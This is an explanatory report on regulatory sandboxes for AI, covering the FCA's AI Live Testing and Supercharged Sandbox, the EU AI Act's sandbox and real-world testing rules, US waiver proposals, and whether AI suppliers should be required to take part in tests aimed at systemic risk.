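# Regulatory sandboxes for high-risk and systemic AI risks, and whether AI suppliers should be required to take part

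## What a regulatory sandbox is, and which risks and third parties are in question

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a public authority supervises the testing of a new product for a limited time, under conditions agreed with the participants. Financial regulators developed the method for young technology firms, and governments now apply it to artificial intelligence. Firms normally apply to join, but people disagree about whether the law should require companies that sell AI to many banks, hospitals and employers to take part. The answer depends on what testing in a sandbox can reveal and whose cooperation it needs.

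A bank might want a chatbot to answer customers' questions about overdrafts, missed payments and savings accounts. It buys access to the underlying language model from a supplier, meaning a company that sells AI models, AI systems or the cloud services they run on. The bank is the deployer because it uses the finished system in its own business. In Britain, it could apply to AI Live Testing, a programme run by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets. Barclays, UBS and part of Lloyds Banking Group are in the programme's second group, which began testing in April 2026, according to FX News Group's *Barclays, Experian, Lloyds, and UBS chosen by FCA to live test AI* (2026).

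Testing with real customers would show the bank and the FCA whether people mistake an explanation of a product for advice to buy it, whether the bank's filters catch a wrong answer about a fee, and how fast an employee takes over when a customer mentions debt trouble. Most of this concerns the bank's own work, which the programme is designed to test. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* defines the "AI system" as the model, the setting in which the firm uses it, the firm's governance and human oversight, its evaluation techniques, and its controls on inputs and outputs. The FCA describes this as testing at the level of the deploying firm. Testing at that level is useful because a model that did well in its maker's tests can still do badly in the bank's version. Firms told the FCA that for many applications a model does not work "out of the box", and that they have to supply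 their own training data and fit the model into existing software.

The supplier holds other facts. The bank and the FCA can send the model questions, but from the answers alone they cannot tell what data the supplier trained it on, which faults the supplier's engineers found before release, or whether the version under test will still be running six months later. If the chatbot starts to misstate a fee in the seventh week, they may not know whether the supplier altered the model or the customers' questions changed. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service*, lists the transparency of third-party models among the worries that firms raised when the FCA proposed the programme. A large bank can bargain for some of this information in its contract, such as notice of changes, but it has much less reason to bargain for what a regulator would most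 want, which is a list of the other banks that rely on the same model.

### Origin and spread

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox*, a November 2015 report to the Treasury, set out the idea of a "safe space" in which businesses could test products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". Its worked example was automated investment advice. A firm would open its advice platform to a limited number of consumers, and human advisers would review each recommendation after the software issued it but before any trade went through. The firm would learn how people used the platform and how its algorithm compared with human judgement, and the advisers would stop bad recommendations before they cost anyone money.

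The FCA's sandbox opened in June 2016. Its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* records that the sandbox supported 50 firms, out of 146 applications, in its first two cohorts (groups that enter a sandbox together and test over the same period). Other countries quickly copied the scheme. In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), the law professor Hilary Allen cites counts of more than 50 countries with their own sandboxes and about 100 initiatives worldwide by 2023, some in fields far from banking, such as self-driving vehicles and legal practice. Allen doubts that the record of sandboxes justifies the enthusiasm for them. AI has become the most common technology among applicants to the FCA's innovation services. It was involved in 37% of applications in 2026, up from 31% a year earlier, according to the FCA's *What we're learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026).

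The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires every member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027. That is a year later than the Act first required, according to the amended text of *Article 57* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The FCA's British report emphasised relief from the ordinary rules, while the Act's definition emphasises supervision and a "sandbox plan", a document in which the authority and the participant agree the objectives, conditions, timeframe and method of the work. Both definitions involve a supervised, time-limited trial. A waiver, which is a temporary exemption from a rule or a promise not to enforce it, is optional.

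### What a sandbox is not

People often confuse regulatory sandboxes with four other procedures.

| Procedure | What happens | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandbox | An authority supervises a time-limited trial of a product under agreed conditions | Findings for the participant and the authority, often in an exit report |
| Test environment | Engineers run a system on isolated computers and data, with or without a regulator | Test results |
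| Pre-market approval | An authority reviews the developer's evidence before anyone may sell the product | Permission or refusal |
| Audit | An auditor compares an existing system, and the records about it, with a standard | An opinion on whether it meets the standard |
| Stress test | An authority sets a severe scenario, and firms work out what it would do to them | An estimate of which firms could withstand the scenario |

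People confuse regulatory sandboxes with test environments because engineers also call an isolated machine a sandbox. The FCA's 2015 report added to the confusion by proposing a "virtual sandbox", a test environment where firms would try products on public or shared data without entering the real market. The FCA now runs two programmes: the Supercharged Sandbox for firms still exploring and experimenting with AI, and AI Live Testing for firms ready to use it. The bank in the example would need both kinds of test. It would use isolated computers and invented accounts to check whether someone can trick the chatbot into revealing a stranger's balance, but that test would not show whether a worried customer understands the reply.

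A sandbox can closely resemble pre-market approval. Under the FCA's original plan, a firm without a licence first had to obtain a restricted one, valid only for the test. In the EU, a participant can ask for written proof of what it did successfully in the sandbox, and the authority also writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. The company may use both documents as evidence that its product complies with the Act, but neither clears the product for sale. A compulsory sandbox that no supplier could leave without a favourable report, however, would amount to a licensing system, and legislators should judge it as one.

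An audit differs from a sandbox mainly in that it needs a fixed product and a fixed standard. In a sandbox, participants expect to change the product as results come in, and the authority may conclude that the rule needs to change too.

Stress tests are the closest model for a sandbox that covers systemic risks. A supervisor runs them across many institutions at once and doesn't have to wait for volunteers, whereas most sandbox trials concern a single firm's product. The FCA's recent stablecoin cohort was closer to a stress test, because it brought together firms that intended to issue UK stablecoins (digital tokens designed to keep a steady value against a currency) to test how proposed requirements would work in practice. For a systemic-risk cohort, the authority would instead need to choose participants so that it could test failures they have in common, or failures that one of them could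 cause in another.

### Three risks with similar names

"High-risk" and "systemic risk" are separate legal and economic ideas, not points on one scale, and "systemic risk" has two meanings.

Under the AI Act, a *high-risk AI system* is one whose use puts it in the Act's strictly regulated class. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) describes two ways a system can enter this class. It can be covered by product safety law, for example as a safety component of a regulated product, or its use can be listed in an annex to the Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the annex's uses. The classification depends on what the system is for, so it does not mean that anyone has found the system dangerous. The 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027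 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so a company that enters a sandbox before the relevant date is preparing for rules that do not yet bind it.

*Financial systemic risk* is the risk that a disturbance spreads until the financial system can no longer provide essential services, such as payments and credit. It arises from the connections between firms. A faulty chatbot at one bank affects that bank and its customers, but the same fault at most large banks at the same time could threaten the whole system, even if the damage looks manageable to a supervisor who examines each bank separately.

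*Model systemic risk* is the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which defines the Act's terms, ties the risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be one that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain".

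Since capabilities are hard to measure, the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train it, and classifies such a model as having systemic risk. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach this threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

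The computing threshold of 10^25 has become outdated because it stays fixed while the most advanced models, which the definition refers to, keep improving. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to revising it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The July amendment did not change the figure in the European Commission's *Article 51* (text as of 27 July 2026), but the article obliges the Commission to adjust the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. An official who plans a sandbox for this class of model should therefore expect the models in it to change.

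Each risk can occur without the other two. A small company's program for sorting job applications is high-risk because employers use it in hiring, but it contains no frontier model and its failure would not disrupt any bank. If twenty investment funds license the same simple trading program and it leads them all to sell the same bonds in the same hour, that is a financial systemic risk, even though the Act does not list trading as a high-risk use and the program took a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations to train. A very capable model that could help an amateur attack a power grid poses a model systemic risk even if no bank, employer or hospital has ever used it.

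The bank's chatbot can come to pose all three kinds of risk. It is outside the high-risk class while it only explains fees, but enters that class once the bank lets it assess people's creditworthiness. If most other large banks build on the same model, this creates a financial risk that no test inside one bank would reveal, and the model may also exceed the computing threshold. Several authorities would then have an interest in the same product: the national bodies that enforce the AI Act, the financial supervisors, and the Commission, which oversees general-purpose models. A proposal for "a sandbox for systemic AI risk" has to specify which of these risks it covers before anyone can judge who should take part.

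### Two kinds of third party

"Third party" is similarly ambiguous. In financial regulation it usually means an outside company on which a firm depends. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, uses it this way in reporting a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. The FCA's October 2026 guidance concerns the same relationship, warning of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). People who evaluate AI models use the term for an outside examiner, so a "third-party test of third-party AI" is an independent tester's examination of a supplier's product.

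An independent tester neither built the system nor deploys it. For AI Live Testing, the FCA has brought in Advai, a British company that specialises in automated testing and assurance of AI systems. The dispute over whether to compel participation is not about these testers, who join under contract, but it affects what they can do, because unless the supplier gives them special access, they have only the questions and answers that the bank already has.

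The third parties in question are AI suppliers, some of which already take part by choice. The FCA's 2015 plan let technology companies use several of the sandbox's options once they had found a licensed financial firm willing to test their product. Investment Week's *Anthropic joins forces with FCA on Supercharged Sandbox to expand AI testing* (2026) reports that the AI developer Anthropic agreed in July 2026 to give firms in the sandbox's second cohort access to its Claude models. Such access helps firms experiment, but it does not by itself oblige the supplier to disclose known faults, keep the same model version throughout a trial or let the regulator test the model directly. A duty to take part would have to cover matters like these. British law already singles out one group of suppliers, the critical third parties, which the Treasury designates because their failure could threaten the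 financial system.

The EU AI Act calls the developer a "provider". Its definition also covers an organisation that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name (*Article 3*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, amended version). The bank may therefore be the provider of its chatbot, while the supplier is the provider of the model inside it. Article 57 opens EU sandboxes to providers and prospective providers of AI *systems*, so the bank could enter with its chatbot and the supplier of the model alone could stay outside. A cloud company that only rents out the computers is not a provider, although the chatbot cannot run without them.

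## Choosing the legal form: guidance, protection from fines, or exemption from rules

An authority that sets up a sandbox has to decide how ordinary law applies during a test. It can leave every rule in force and offer advice, as the FCA does in AI Live Testing. It can keep the rules but promise not to fine participants who follow the agreed plan, as under the EU AI Act. Or it can grant a waiver, as Utah does and as two US Senate bills would let federal agencies do.

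| Legal form | What the participant gains | What the participant still owes |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | The authority's view of how existing rules apply to the product | Compliance with every rule, the usual penalties for a breach, and compensation for damage |
| Protection from fines | Guidance, an exit report, and no fine for a breach if it followed the plan in good faith | Compliance, compensation for damage, and a halt to the test if the authority orders one |
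| Waiver | Freedom from a named rule for a fixed period | Compliance with every other rule and with the conditions of the waiver |

### Guidance with every rule in force

A bank that tests its chatbot with the FCA must still follow the ordinary rules. If the chatbot misleads a customer about a fee, the customer can complain, the bank may owe redress, and the FCA can act against the bank just as it could without the test. The test gives the bank an early view of how the FCA interprets rules that predate the technology, such as when explaining a savings account becomes regulated advice.

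Guidance helps a firm that is unsure how the rules apply to its product, but not one whose product a clear rule forbids. It is also awkward for a firm to reveal faults to the regulator that can punish it for them, and the firm has to trust the regulator's discretion. British law allows the FCA to waive many of its own rules in individual cases, so it is not limited to offering guidance.

### The EU model: a plan, a supervisor and a limit on fines

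Articles 57 to 61 of the AI Act contain the EU's rules on sandboxes and on testing with the public. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended several of them. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Each member state has until 2 August 2027 to build its own sandbox, share one with other states, or join an existing one that gives its companies equivalent coverage.

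The sandbox is for systems that are not yet on the market or in service. Before work starts, the provider and the authority agree on a sandbox plan. Since the Omnibus, if a participant also wants to test in the real world, the same plan covers those arrangements. Suppose the bank extends its chatbot to assess people's creditworthiness, which makes it a high-risk system. The plan might limit the trial to 2,000 loan applicants over four months, require a loan officer to review every refusal, and stop the trial if the gap in refusal rates between men and women reaches a set level. The Act lets the two parties decide such terms, provided that the terms include appropriate safeguards.

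During the trial the authority keeps all its normal powers. If a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights emerges, the Act requires adequate mitigation. If no effective mitigation is possible, the authority can temporarily or permanently suspend the test or the company's participation. It must then inform the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most capable models and some AI systems.

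Participants also remain liable for damage. If the chatbot wrongly refuses a loan and the applicant loses a house purchase as a result, they can bring a claim under ordinary EU and national liability law. But under paragraph 12, which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* reproduces in its current form, authorities may not impose administrative fines on a participant for breaches of the AI Act if it observes the plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. Outside the sandbox, a large company that breaches the high-risk duties risks a fine of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

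The protection from fines has several gaps. It extends to other laws only where the authority responsible for them took an active part in the supervision and gave guidance on compliance. A bank that feeds applicants' personal data into its system will therefore want the data protection authority to take part, and Article 57 requires the national sandbox authority to involve it. The protection covers only fines, so an authority can still order a company to correct a system. The drafting is also inconsistent, because the sentence on liability names "providers and prospective providers", while the sentence on fines mentions only prospective providers. A company that already sells AI and enters the sandbox with a new product is arguably a prospective provider of that product, but it would be wise to settle the point in the terms of participation.

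This protection adds little for some participants. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, so a participant that works only on isolated computers has few duties under the Act that it could breach. A trial that finishes before the postponed high-risk duties take effect is also unlikely to lead to a fine for breaching them, whether or not it takes place in a sandbox. For these participants, the EU form is closer to the British one than its wording suggests, because both amount to guidance and a record of the work.

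### What the exit report is worth

The record has a more definite use in the EU, because a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before the provider can sell it. Some providers do the assessment themselves, and others need a notified body, an independent organisation officially authorised to do it. Notified bodies, and the national authorities that police products on sale, must take the exit report "positively into account" to speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent".

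Neither phrase gives a company a right to a particular result. The exit report also doesn't create a presumption of conformity, as following a harmonised standard does. Under that presumption, an authority that thinks the system falls short has the burden of showing it. Harmonised standards are technical standards that the Commission requests from European standards bodies, and they are badly late. According to the European Parliament's timeline, one of them, on quality management, came out in October 2026 and the rest were still in development. Until they are published, a detailed exit report may be some of the better evidence that a small company with no standard to follow can offer.

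The Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where member states coordinate enforcement, can read an exit report only if the provider agrees, and publishing it requires the explicit consent of both the provider and the authority. These limits are reasonable for trade secrets but work badly for a fault in a model that many companies share. Suppose a Spanish hospital's triage system misreads drug doses because of a flaw in the model the hospital licensed, and the system's provider declines to release the report. A German authority supervising a different product built on the same model might have to discover the flaw again. National authorities must publish annual reports, or abstracts of them, that include incidents and lessons learned. These could include a general warning, but a summary a year later would be much less useful than the test results.

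### Testing on members of the public

Companies can test a high-risk system in the real world outside a sandbox. Under Article 60, a provider can submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The test can last six months, and the provider can extend it by six more. A company that takes this route gets no exit report and no protection from fines.

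The people on whom the provider tests the system must normally give informed consent, as defined in Article 61. Before the test, they must be told its purpose, how long it will last, what it will involve for them, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They can refuse, or withdraw at any time, without being disadvantaged. The provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, must report serious incidents, and is liable for damage.

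Until this year, Article 60 covered only the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit. The Omnibus extended it to AI in a group of regulated products that includes medical devices, and added Article 60a for another group that includes aircraft and motor vehicles. Each member state can decide whether to allow these tests. If it does, it must first adopt a framework and notify the Commission, and the company and the authority must agree on a plan. Article 60a keeps most of the safeguards in Article 60 but does not require the provider to be able to reverse the system's decisions, presumably because some decisions, such as braking, cannot be reversed.

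Article 59 lets sandbox participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only to develop, train or test systems that serve a substantial public interest in fields such as health, energy and transport. Participants may use the data only if anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough, and they must keep it in an isolated environment and delete it afterwards. A hospital's tumour detector might qualify, but the bank's credit assessment would be much less likely to.

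### A sandbox for the whole Union

The Omnibus also added Article 57(3a), under which the AI Office "may establish" a sandbox at EU level but does not have to. The sandbox would cover the systems listed in Article 75(1), which the AI Office alone supervises.

That list has two parts:

- systems that run on a general-purpose model, where the same provider, or companies in the same corporate group, developed both the system and the model;
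- systems that are themselves very large online platforms or search engines under EU law, or that form part of one.

The European Parliament and Council excluded from the first item systems related to regulated products and systems for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice. They also excluded certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions, because other authorities supervise them.

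If an AI supplier sells a customer-service chatbot built on its own model, that product could enter the AI Office's sandbox. If a bank builds a chatbot on the same model, the bank's product belongs in a national sandbox, because the bank and the supplier are separate businesses. One model could therefore appear in the AI Office's sandbox and in a dozen national ones, each time inside a different product and under a different supervisor. Each sandbox would test the product rather than the model itself. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are separate and do not depend on a sandbox.

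The AI Office must also give priority to small companies, start-ups and firms that have just outgrown the small-company category. This supports the Act's aim of helping small firms enter the market, but it fits this sandbox's scope poorly because few small companies develop both a general-purpose model and the product that runs on it.

### The common rules and the Council's recommendation

Article 58 obliges the Commission to adopt common rules for AI sandboxes. According to Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), an entry in a Norwegian database of EU law, the Commission adopted them as Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487 on 10 November 2026 and published them the next day, eleven months after it released a draft. The rules apply to national, joint and EU-level sandboxes.

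According to the regulation's introductory recitals, authorities should use the same criteria and templates everywhere and recognise each other's results. Small companies and public bodies should take part free of charge, apart from exceptional costs, and an authority can charge other participants no more than it spends on them. A rejected applicant should be able to appeal, see its file and learn the reasons.

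In April, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) raised the worry that providers might seek out the less strict national sandboxes. Common criteria are partly an answer to this. However, the recitals let authorities concentrate for a period on particular sectors, such as those where companies find the law hardest to apply. An authority could use this freedom to bring in several banks or hospitals with similar systems at the same time, which is a step towards a systemic-risk cohort, though it would still be choosing among applicants.

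On 4 December 2026 the member states agreed on a Council recommendation on regulatory sandboxes in general. Under the recommendation, a sandbox may include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, as The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports. States should set clear conditions for taking part, which could cover eligibility, liability, intellectual property, confidential information and the route to market after the test. They should also have procedures to suspend or end experiments that fail or could cause harm. Governments involved in a cross-border sandbox are expected to agree how to permit the experiment and which authority is responsible for what.

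The Commission had proposed the recommendation on 9 September, alongside a draft European Innovation Act. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, concedes that the proposal looks like modest administrative coordination but reads it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. That may prove right for national rules, where a government can try out an exemption and repeal the rule if nothing goes wrong. The effect is smaller for AI, because a recommendation is not binding and cannot authorise a member state to exempt companies from the AI Act. Officials designing a national AI sandbox must still work within Article 57.

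### Waivers in the United States

American proposals start from a different complaint: some rules block useful products no matter how well a company understands them, so guidance cannot solve the problem.

Utah has the most developed approach. Since 2024, its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, part of the state's Department of Commerce, has been able to sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with a company and any state agency whose rules are involved. The agreement can reduce fines, give the company time to correct a breach before it faces a penalty, or lift a requirement during the trial. It can also set out when the company must compensate users. In return, the company accepts a list of safeguards and limits on the trial, such as its area or number of users. An agreement lasts up to twelve months, and the office can extend it once. State laws that the agreement does not mention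 still apply, as does federal law, which Utah cannot waive.

In January 2026 Utah announced a trial with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and after that the system can renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor approving each one. Advice from a regulator could not have made this lawful where the law reserves the decision for a licensed professional. The risk is fairly well contained, because a wrong renewal would affect the patient who asked for it.

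Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025 to bring waivers to the federal level. A company would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for relief from named federal regulations, describe the benefits and foreseeable risks of its product, and explain how it would reduce those risks. The office would send the application to the agencies responsible for the rules. A waiver would last two years, and renewals could extend it to ten. Congress would receive reports on the programme so that it could change or repeal rules the trials had shown to be unnecessary.

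Cruz argues that rules from before modern AI hold back American companies competing with China, and that a temporary, supervised exemption is a careful way to find out which rules are obsolete. Cruz also denies that a sandbox is a free pass, since participants would still have to follow any law that had not been waived. The argument for testing rules this way has some merit, because a regulator that never lets anyone operate without a rule has little evidence of what the rule achieves.

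The length of the waivers weakens the argument, though. Two years is a plausible experiment, but after ten, a company has built its business around the exemption while its competitors have kept paying to comply with the rules. Letting companies appeal to the Office of Science and Technology Policy after a specialist agency refuses a waiver is also a problem, because the office advises the president and does not inspect hospitals, aircraft or banks. Supporters can reply that an agency is a poor judge of its own rules. That is a fair argument for outside review of refusals, but the reviewer would need technical staff who could understand the agency's concerns.

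The Senate's bill on AI testing in finance, the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act, would leave decisions with the financial regulators. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, is its lead sponsor in the Senate. A bank or other regulated firm would propose a test project along with an "alternative compliance strategy", another way to achieve the purpose of the rule it wants relief from. The regulator would have 90 days to decide. If it missed the deadline, the project would be approved automatically.

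The sponsors want automatic approval to stop regulators from blocking projects by delay, and a firm with a product to launch does need a decision date. But automatic approval treats a missed deadline as a finding that the project is safe, when the staff may only have been busy. An agency with forty applications and enough experts for ten would approve many of the rest without assessing them. Reviews of complicated projects, including those in which several firms' systems interact, would be most likely to run out of time. Applicants would also have less reason to answer the agency's questions promptly.

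The EU's 30-day rule for real-world tests has a milder version of the same defect. If the regulator doesn't answer in time, the testing plan is approved but the Act's safeguards still apply, whereas under the Senate bill a missed deadline would waive a rule. Congress could keep the deadline and avoid most of the danger by pausing it while the agency waits for information, or by limiting automatic approval to trials with few customers and a low limit on possible losses. Other applications that miss the deadline could go to a named senior official, who must decide them and give reasons.

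The finance bill would also require the applicant to show that its project poses no systemic risk. This condition is sensible, but a single firm cannot really meet it because it does not know how many competitors use the same model or how their systems would react at the same time.

Neither bill currently binds anyone. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

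### When the risk falls on people outside the test

Most sandbox protections cover the people in the trial, who can read an explanation, refuse to take part, withdraw, and ask a human to review a decision. These protections do not help a pensioner whose fund loses money because several banks' AI systems sold the same bonds at once. The pensioner is not a customer of those banks, did not consent to the test, and may never learn that it took place.

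Guidance has a great advantage for people outside the sandbox because it removes none of their legal protections. Under the British form, firms in a sandbox must still follow the capital requirements, trading rules and duties to customers that protect outsiders. The authority also does not have to predict who might be harmed before it lets a trial begin. However, it loses the chance to learn whether a different rule would work better, and firms may tell it less if they fear the consequences of being candid.

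Protection from fines can improve that candour, because a company that discovers a dangerous fault during a trial has less reason to hide it if disclosure will not bring a fine. This is the best justification for such protection where risks spread. The argument is stronger for a supplier whose model is built into many other companies' products, because its engineers may know of the fault long before any bank or hospital does. People outside the trial keep their right to compensation, but a claim for damages is a weak remedy when a loss has passed through a market, because the pensioner would have to show which system caused it.

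The EU's power to stop a sandbox test under Article 57 refers to significant risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a disorderly fall in bond prices is not obviously any of these. A financial supervisor that takes part in an AI sandbox should therefore make sure that either the sandbox plan or its own powers under financial law let it halt a test that endangers the market.

Waivers are the hardest of the three forms to defend, because the firm and the authority agree to suspend a rule that may exist to protect someone who isn't part of the negotiation. Waiving the rule that a doctor must sign each prescription renewal mostly affects patients who have chosen the service, while waiving a limit on trading losses affects everyone on the other side of the market. An authority could reasonably refuse the second kind of waiver altogether, or grant it only if the firm can cap the possible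 loss and has set aside the money to cover it.

Some exemptions would make people outside the sandbox safer. For example, a confidentiality rule might prevent five banks from showing one another and their supervisor how the same model failed at each bank. A temporary exemption from that rule would let them find a common fault while every rule that protects the public stayed in place.

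## Admitting participants and running the tests

Once an authority has chosen the legal form, it must decide whom to admit, what to test, when to stop a test and what to publish afterwards. The FCA's AI Live Testing is a good example of these steps because the FCA has published its entry conditions and a summary of the comments it received on the original plan.

### Eligibility

Participation in AI Live Testing is voluntary. The FCA's *Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025) opened the programme to firms that provide or support financial services in the UK, including companies that supply AI models "material to financial services and markets". A supplier could therefore apply in its own right, but only with a particular use of its model, because the FCA ties each firm's place to one use. Ed Towers, who heads the FCA's advanced analytics unit, explains in *AI Live Testing* (2026) that the programme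 does not test foundation models, another name for general-purpose models, because the FCA thinks it can understand the risks of AI only in a specific use. That is true of most faults in the bank's chatbot, but less so of a fault that appears in every product built on the same model. Eight separate trials might record such a fault as eight local problems.

The FCA also requires a product that is nearly ready for customers. Under its terms of reference, the firm must have a working proof of concept (POC), plan to deploy it within a few months, have identified the risks specific to AI and have done some testing. Uses in areas such as marketing, human resources and IT may be ineligible. The FCA requires this level of readiness because many AI projects stall just before launch. Firms told it that their prototypes often worked but went no further because of regulatory uncertainty or a shortage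 of skills. Towers calls this "POC paralysis".

Late entry gives realistic results, but by then the bank has chosen a supplier, signed a contract and connected the model to its software, so it will be reluctant to start again if the trial shows that a different model would have been safer. Changes are easier to make if the bank enters early, but the results then describe a prototype that may have little in common with the final product.

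The FCA avoids choosing between the two by also running the Supercharged Sandbox, which gives earlier-stage firms computing power, technical support and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones). A bank could use it to compare three suppliers' models on synthetic accounts, then bring the best one to AI Live Testing. But the FCA has to pay for two programmes, and firms may not apply what they learn in the first to the second.

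When entry is voluntary, the products tested are probably better than those on the market generally, because a firm that is worried about its system has little reason to show it to the regulator. The FCA can learn from the volunteers how to run a good test, but it should not treat their error rates as typical of British finance.

### Application and selection

Applications for the second cohort opened on 19 January 2026, and the FCA later extended the deadline from 2 March to 24 March. A panel drawn from several parts of the FCA chose the participants. It considered how new each use was, how much it might benefit consumers and markets, and whether the cohort broadly represented the financial sector, including both small and large firms. The FCA planned for five to ten firms in each cohort, so a firm could meet every condition and still not get in.

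The FCA (2026) chose eight firms for the second cohort: Barclays, UBS, Scottish Widows (part of Lloyds Banking Group), the credit reference agency Experian, the payments company GoCardless, and three smaller firms, Aereve, Coadjute and Palindrome. Scottish Widows had also been in the first cohort, with NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Gain Credit, Homeprotect and Snorkl. The first cohort concentrated on services for ordinary customers, such as help with debt, financial advice and complaints. The second covers a wider range of uses, including some products for other businesses.

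These uses need very different tests:

- *Credit score insights.* The system explains a score to a consumer. Testers can compare the explanation with the data behind the score and ask the consumer what they understood.
- *Targeted support for investments.* The firm suggests options designed for a group of customers in similar circumstances. A suggestion can suit the group and still be wrong for one person in it, and the loss may take years to appear.
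- *Agentic payments.* The AI system itself starts payments. One error can send money to the wrong account, so the trial needs a limit on each payment and a way to recall it.
- *Anti-money-laundering detection and identity checks.* The firm can investigate the customers whom the system flags, but it does not know how many criminals the system missed. It has to add known cases to the data or compare the system with another method.

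A varied cohort lets the FCA see many products but makes them hard to compare. If only one firm tests agentic payments and its trial goes badly, the FCA cannot easily tell whether the firm made a mistake or the idea is unsafe. Admitting three firms with the same use would make the cause easier to identify, but would leave two other uses untested. Admitting more firms would help with both problems, but each firm needs time from specialists in regulation and in AI testing.

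In the EU, selection starts with the law's risk classes. *The Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) proposes a helpdesk that gives applicants a questionnaire to work out which class their system belongs to. Providers of minimal-risk systems would stay with the helpdesk. Those with only transparency duties could apply for regulatory guidance, and those with high-risk systems would normally apply for both guidance and technical testing. A provider whose system involves a banned practice would have to change the system or stop. This sorting saves expert time for the systems that most need it, but it relies on providers' own descriptions of their products, so the authority should check the classification again after admission, as the paper recommends.

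### The test plan

AI Live Testing has three phases, and the first two produce the plan. In the *discovery* phase, the firm and the FCA discuss what the system is for, how it works, who oversees it and what could go wrong, including for the wider market where relevant. In *framework validation*, they examine whether the firm's proposed tests, controls and monitoring would detect those problems. The firm begins the third phase, testing in the live market, only after completing the first two.

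Much of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a pass. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) covers 67 responses, 15 from regulated firms and 52 from technology companies, universities, trade associations and others. Almost all respondents pointed out that an AI system can give different answers to the same question, so one correct answer proves little. They asked whether a system needed 90% or 95% accuracy, and whether it had to match a human employee or do much better. One firm reported anecdotally that AI was expected to be perfect or nearly so, even when it would outperform a person.

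The answers to these questions depend on how the system is used. A complaints system that misroutes 5% of letters causes delay, but a payments system that misroutes 5% of transfers is unusable. The plan therefore has to express each legal duty as something testers can count. Buscemi and colleagues divide that work into six stages, adapted from a method developed by the Research Institutes of Sweden. The high-risk version of the bank's chatbot, which assesses loan applicants, shows how the stages work.

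1. *Define the objective.* The AI Act requires providers to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The bank and the technical experts turn this into a question: does the system refuse women more often than men in similar financial circumstances?
2. *Choose a type of test.* The experts choose a comparison of refusal rates between groups.
3. *Choose a method.* They look for a standard or a published method that fixes how to match applicants on income and debt and how to calculate the gap.
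4. *Build the test environment.* They assemble the data, software and dashboards, and record the versions so that someone else can repeat the test.
5. *Run the test.*
6. *Report the results.* The experts and the provider write up the findings, discuss them with the authority and decide what to change.

None of these stages determines how large a gap in refusal rates should require the bank to act. Suppose the plan allows a gap of up to two percentage points, and the trial covers 1,000 women and 1,000 men. If the system treats both groups identically and refuses 10% of each, the measured gap will still reach two points by chance in about one trial in seven. A stricter limit would cause more false alarms, while a looser one would leave real discrimination undetected. With 4,000 people in each group, the chance of a false alarm falls to about one in 330, but the trial takes four times as long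 or exposes four times as many applicants to an unproven system.

Buscemi and colleagues have the provider and the experts define the objectives, and the authority coordinate the next stage. The authority should have a larger role in setting the limits, because the provider benefits from lenient ones. It should also set them before the trial, since it is easy to find a reason to accept a gap of 2.3 points after seeing it.

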